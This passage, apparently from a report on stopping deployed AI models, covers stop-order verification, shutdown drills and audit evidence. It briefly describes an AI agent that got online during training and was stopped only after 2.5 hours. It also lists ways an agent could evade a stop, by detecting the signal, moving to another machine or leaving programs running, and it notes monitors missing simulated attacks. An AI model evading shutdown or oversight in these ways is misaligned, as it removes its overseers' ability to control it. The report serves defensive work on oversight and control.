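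Calling back to verify a stop order takes a few minutes. Suppose a company receives one genuine order every five years and one convincing forgery every two, and that a ten-minute call exposes every forgery. Without the call, the company suffers an average of 0.5 false stops a year. With it, the company avoids those stops but obeys genuine orders late, running the model for an average of two extra minutes a year (0.2 × 10). The call is worthwhile unless each extra minute does more than a quarter as much harm as a false stop of the whole fleet. In the rare emergency where it might, the company can suspend the most dangerous function first and call afterwards.

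The phone number used to confirm an order must come from the company's own list, since a forger could put their own number in the letter. A second number is useful in case nobody answers the first. The company should also call to confirm any message lifting an order, because somebody who wants a dangerous model running again could forge that too. A digital signature on the order would help, but the company should still call, because an intruder who had taken over the official's computer might be able to sign an order but would find it harder to answer the official's phone.

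The log protects both sides if they later disagree about what the order said. It is append-only and records the exact wording and time of each order and each message lifting one. The ordering department, the company and an independent body, such as a court, each keep a copy. If the order is secret, the company can publish only its hash. Outsiders could guess the wording of a short order and check their guesses against the hash, so the sender should add a long random number to the order before hashing it. A log like this in June could later have shown whether the government's stated reasons had changed since the letter, without making the flaw public at the time.

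The company can also divide its fleet by country so that it can obey one government without applying the order to everyone else. The robot company can do this fairly easily because each robot works at a known warehouse. The operator of a hosted model may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. If the operator expects orders aimed at one group of users, it has to decide beforehand how to identify them and whether doing so is worth the loss of privacy for everyone else.

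Users need to be told when a stop is deliberate. Warehouse staff who mistake it for a fault may try to restart the robots by hand, much as some Chromecast owners reset their devices. They may also start moving heavy loads themselves in the aisles where the robots are standing. The notice should tell them which robots have stopped, whether the robots are safe to move, and when to expect more news, even if the law forbids the company to say who gave the order.

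## Test the stop and show the evidence

On 20 September 2026, a monitoring system at OpenAI raised an alarm about an AI agent in a training run, about 12 minutes after the trouble began. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A test might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop before OpenAI needed to use it.

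Refineries and chemical plants have long had this problem. An emergency shutdown system may go unused for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests the system or needs it.

### How industry measures a shutdown system

The shutdown system on a pressure vessel might consist of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve. *TPK4120*, a set of Norwegian university lecture notes (Vatn, 2022), gives such a system two functions. It must act when a dangerous condition arises, which engineers call a demand, and it must not act at any other time. This resembles the always/never rule for nuclear weapons. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for such systems, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries, such as chemicals. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects chemical plants, and its *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* treats both standards as good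 practice.

The main measure in these standards is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system has a dangerous fault and could not act if needed. The name is slightly misleading, because the figure does not depend on whether a demand occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe it as the average share of time the system is out of action.

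Suppose that dangerous faults nobody notices arise at a rate λ, and that a test at regular intervals of length τ finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero to λτ, and its average is half of that:

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

The table applies this to a stop command that develops one hidden fault every ten years on average. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows a PFD between 1% and 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

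| Time between tests | PFD | Average time out of action | Falls in the range for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 18 days a year | Level 1 |
| One month | 0.4% | 1.5 days a year | Level 2 |
| One week | 0.1% | 8 hours a year | Level 3, barely |

A company should report the rate of spurious trips along with the PFD. A spurious trip is an activation without a demand, which for an AI fleet means a false stop. Adding a second, independent stop route lowers the PFD for yearly tests from 5% to (λτ)²/3, or 0.33%, but either route can then stop the fleet by mistake.

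The 0.33% figure also depends on the two routes never failing for the same reason. If a tenth of the faults disable both, the figure rises to about 0.8%. Vatn shows that the timing of the tests also matters. Testing the second route halfway between tests of the first, instead of on the same day, cuts the risk from independent faults by 38% with no extra tests.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test can be impractical or even dangerous. HSE's example is a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, which nobody can test without destroying it.

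HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* considers a valve that staff can fully test only every four years, when the plant shuts down. With illustrative fault rates, the valve's probability of failure on demand is 3.2%. A partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because they never reveal some faults.

An operator that tests its stop command on only part of a fleet has the same difficulty. Suppose stopping one data centre reveals 60% of the hidden faults, and only stopping the whole fleet reveals the rest. With monthly partial tests and one full test a year, the PFD is about 2.3%. Daily partial tests would reduce it only to 2%, while a second full test each year would reduce it to about 1.3%.

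Software also fails differently from valves. Vatn points out that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. A stop command is more likely to break because somebody changed the code that receives it, and it then stays broken on every machine running the new version. The operator should test the stop on fixed dates and after each change to the software it depends on.

A new system has no fault record to estimate λ from, and a few successful drills are weak evidence that the stop works. A stop that fails 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes about 300 passes in a row. The operator could run 300 tests in a month by stopping ten randomly chosen copies a day, but this would test only the last step, not the people or the approval tools.

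HSE also wants tests to be much more frequent than demands, so that a test finds any fault before the system is needed. If a company needs to stop its model about once a year, testing the stop once a year is not enough.

Most seriously, the formula leaves out adversaries. It treats faults and demands as unrelated, but an intruder who wants to keep a model running will disable the stop command just before the operator needs it. A monthly test offers little protection against this, because the intruder can act the day after one. It helps to send a harmless signed message along the stop route every few minutes and raise an alarm if any machine fails to answer. The company can also hold drills in which colleagues play intruders with a stolen administrator account and try to block the stop. If a real intruder blocks the stop, expiring permissions provide some protection.

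### A drill for a hosted model

For the hosted model with 12,000 copies in three data centres, the company could stop the 4,000 copies in one data centre each month, choosing a different site each time. The drill should use a real stop command, signed for that site only, because a special test command might run through different code. The company should clearly mark messages to staff as an exercise and leave out the phrase "this is not a drill", which misled an officer in Hawaii.

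The company times each stage separately.

| Stage | Starts with | Ends with | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The alarm | A named person acknowledges it | 3 minutes |
| Decision | The acknowledgement | Somebody orders the stop | 6 minutes |
| Sending | The order | The command leaves the stop service | 1 minute |
| Halt | The command leaves | The last copy confirms that it has stopped | 2 minutes |
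| Outside check | The last confirmation | Test requests to that site from outside go unanswered | 3 minutes |

The total is 15 minutes. In September, OpenAI's staff also acknowledged the alert in three minutes, so a company that measured only its response to alerts would have counted that as a success.

If 3,996 copies confirm that they have stopped and four do not, someone has to find out whether those four have stopped or are still running without reporting back. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a stop command can fail. The command may reach the wrong copy, or the copy may have moved to another machine. Programs that an agent started may keep running after the agent stops. The agent may detect the signal and act before the shutdown is complete. A shutdown that waits for the model to finish its work may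 never end if the model does not respond. The company can simulate each of these failures in a different month.

During the drill, other staff watch the services that depend on the model. They check that the other two sites can carry the load, that agents halfway through a task have not left files in two places, and that urgent customers are served first. They may find that the program that sorts the company's alarms uses the model the drill has just stopped. A drill at night is less disruptive, because if night-time traffic needs only 6,000 copies, the remaining 8,000 are enough. If the 4,000 stopped copies take three hours to reload, each drill takes up about 0.14% of the month's capacity.

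Fully stopping the system, perhaps twice a year and with notice to customers, would show whether the backup model can cope and whether staff can still reach their tools. Some smaller drills should come without warning, since people who know about a drill keep their phones nearby. Others should begin with a forged order, to see whether staff call back before obeying. A company that rehearses only genuine orders trains its staff to obey quickly, which could increase false stops.

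The drill also covers restarting the model. Before approving the restart, the two approvers should check which weights will load and confirm that the cause of the stop is resolved. The person who stopped the model can also try to approve its restart, which the software should refuse. After the approval, the copies return in groups.

### How fast is fast enough

Carlucci and colleagues offer a way to set the standard for passing the test. They used public documents to reconstruct a generic company that uses an AI coding agent internally, then applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries. One resulting requirement is that the company must be able to detect and interrupt any safety-relevant action faster than the AI system can carry it out.

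Few human responses could meet this standard. If detection takes 12 minutes and the stop takes 15, an agent has 27 minutes to act, and it may need only seconds to publish a file. Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the system down or holding back its outputs until the overseers catch up. The company in this example could delay everything its agents publish by 30 minutes. It could not delay a chatbot's replies that long, so it needs an automatic filter for those.

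Second, no technical or operational dependency may prevent a rollback or an emergency shutdown at any time. For example, an alarm program that runs on the model being stopped would be such a dependency if staff needed it to direct the shutdown. If the company finds a dependency like this, it must remove the obstacle before the system may continue safety-relevant actions. If a failed shutdown has caused harm, the company must stop the system another way, by ending its processes at the infrastructure level, isolating it from the network or revoking its credentials.

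The paper also sets conditions for restarting a system after harm has occurred. The company must review everything the system did while oversight was too slow, repair the damage and change the design so that the gap cannot recur. These conditions are reasonable after a serious incident, but meeting them could take weeks, and a hospital that depends on the model would need another service in the meantime.

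These requirements come from analysis, and the researchers had no operational data to test them against. They used a language model to generate candidate failure scenarios and warn that the list may be incomplete. It is still better to plan a drill from this list than to start without one.

### What an auditor should ask for

A company can describe an excellent stop procedure that nobody has ever used. An auditor should therefore ask for records that would look different if a control did not work.

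| Evidence | How to check it | A failure behind the request |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of commands and approvals, held where the company's administrators cannot alter them | Compare a sample with the company's own copy | Stryker's intruders used a file that hid their activity |
| Alerts on the company's own releases | Publish a harmless unapproved file and time the alert | TanStack learned of its breach from outsiders |
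| Records of refused commands | Submit a prompt change with one approval missing | Someone bypassed xAI's review of Grok's prompt |
| Drill results, including failures | Compare the reported times with the logs, and attend a drill | OpenAI's automatic stop did not work in September |
| A completed replacement of a signing key | Confirm that test machines accept the new key and reject the old one | OpenAI had to replace its certificates twice in one spring |
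| A list of exceptions to access rules, with their ages | Ask who still needs the oldest ones | An overly broad token let an outsider alter Amazon Q |

A record that shows no refused commands all year is suspicious. Perhaps nobody made a mistake, but the check may be switched off. An auditor can find out in a minute by sending an invalid command. Perfect drill results should raise similar doubts.

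The auditor should also ask who has authority to stop the model. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks they studied identify an officer who can expand a model's internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict that use. They stress that the companies may have assigned this role without disclosing it.

Some of this evidence would help an attacker. A list of exceptions shows where the defences are weak, and detailed drill times show how long an intruder has to act. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. For example, a company could publish its median time from alert to halt and show the auditor the results for each site.

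### What the rules require and what developers have published

Illinois has gone furthest among American states in requiring audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's new requirement for a yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this requirement from 1 January 2028 on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

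Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

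The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a published safety framework. These include responding to critical safety incidents, managing the risks of internal use, and protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, but not having or testing a shutdown capability. An auditor would probably examine the stop command only if the developer's own framework mentioned it, which gives a cautious developer a reason to leave it out. However, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff and given them enough authority, and a determined auditor could use this to ask who can stop a model.

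Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Other proposals come closer to testing the stop itself. Stan reports that Governor Newsom's September order directs California officials to advance a kill switch and check regularly that it works. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would have officials verify a shutdown only after they had ordered it, using an audit if necessary. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards could specify how to run a drill.

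No leading AI developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill on a deployed model. The public evidence comes from real events, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models within hours in June and OpenAI's slow stop in September. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the times for the September stop within a week, since they were embarrassing and more informative than a promise.

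Developers have published more about detection. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. The research organisation METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. These results matter because nobody orders a stop for a problem they have not noticed, but the tests do not show how long a stop takes or whether it works.

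The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials. MuleSoft says an order to stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". A customer should ask to see that claim tested.

### Rehearsing the loss of a model

Customers of a hosted model cannot test its stop command, but they can practise working without the model. McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The plan may have to cover several weeks, as the 18-day loss of Fable 5 in June showed.

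A customer can begin by blocking its own access to the model for an afternoon, first in a test system and then in one department. This often shows which programs use the model, including some whose suppliers never mentioned it. Some programs will report an error, while others may wait indefinitely or keep repeating the request. The most dangerous programs treat a missing response as if the model had found no problems. For example, suppose a hospital uses a model to search patients' notes for warning signs. If the model stops and the screen shows no warnings, the nurses may think all the patients are well.

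The customer then tries its alternatives. A second model from the same developer would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available, but it would not help if the developer's whole service stopped. A model from another company is safer if it runs in different data centres. Staff should test it on real work in advance, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. They also need an account with enough capacity, since thousands of other customers may try to switch on the same day.

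During a stop, some work will have to go back to people. Suppose a hospital's model drafts 600 discharge letters a day, and its staff can write 240 by hand. During an 18-day stop, the backlog grows by 360 letters a day and reaches 6,480. If the hospital can then clear 240 extra letters a day, it needs another 27 days to catch up. In a rehearsal, doctors can decide which 240 letters should come first and check whether staff can still write them without the model.

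Customers should also rehearse returning to a model after a shutdown. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it had added a new filter, so requests that worked before the shutdown might have failed afterwards. Customers should keep a set of typical requests with acceptable answers, and run those requests before moving urgent work back to the model.
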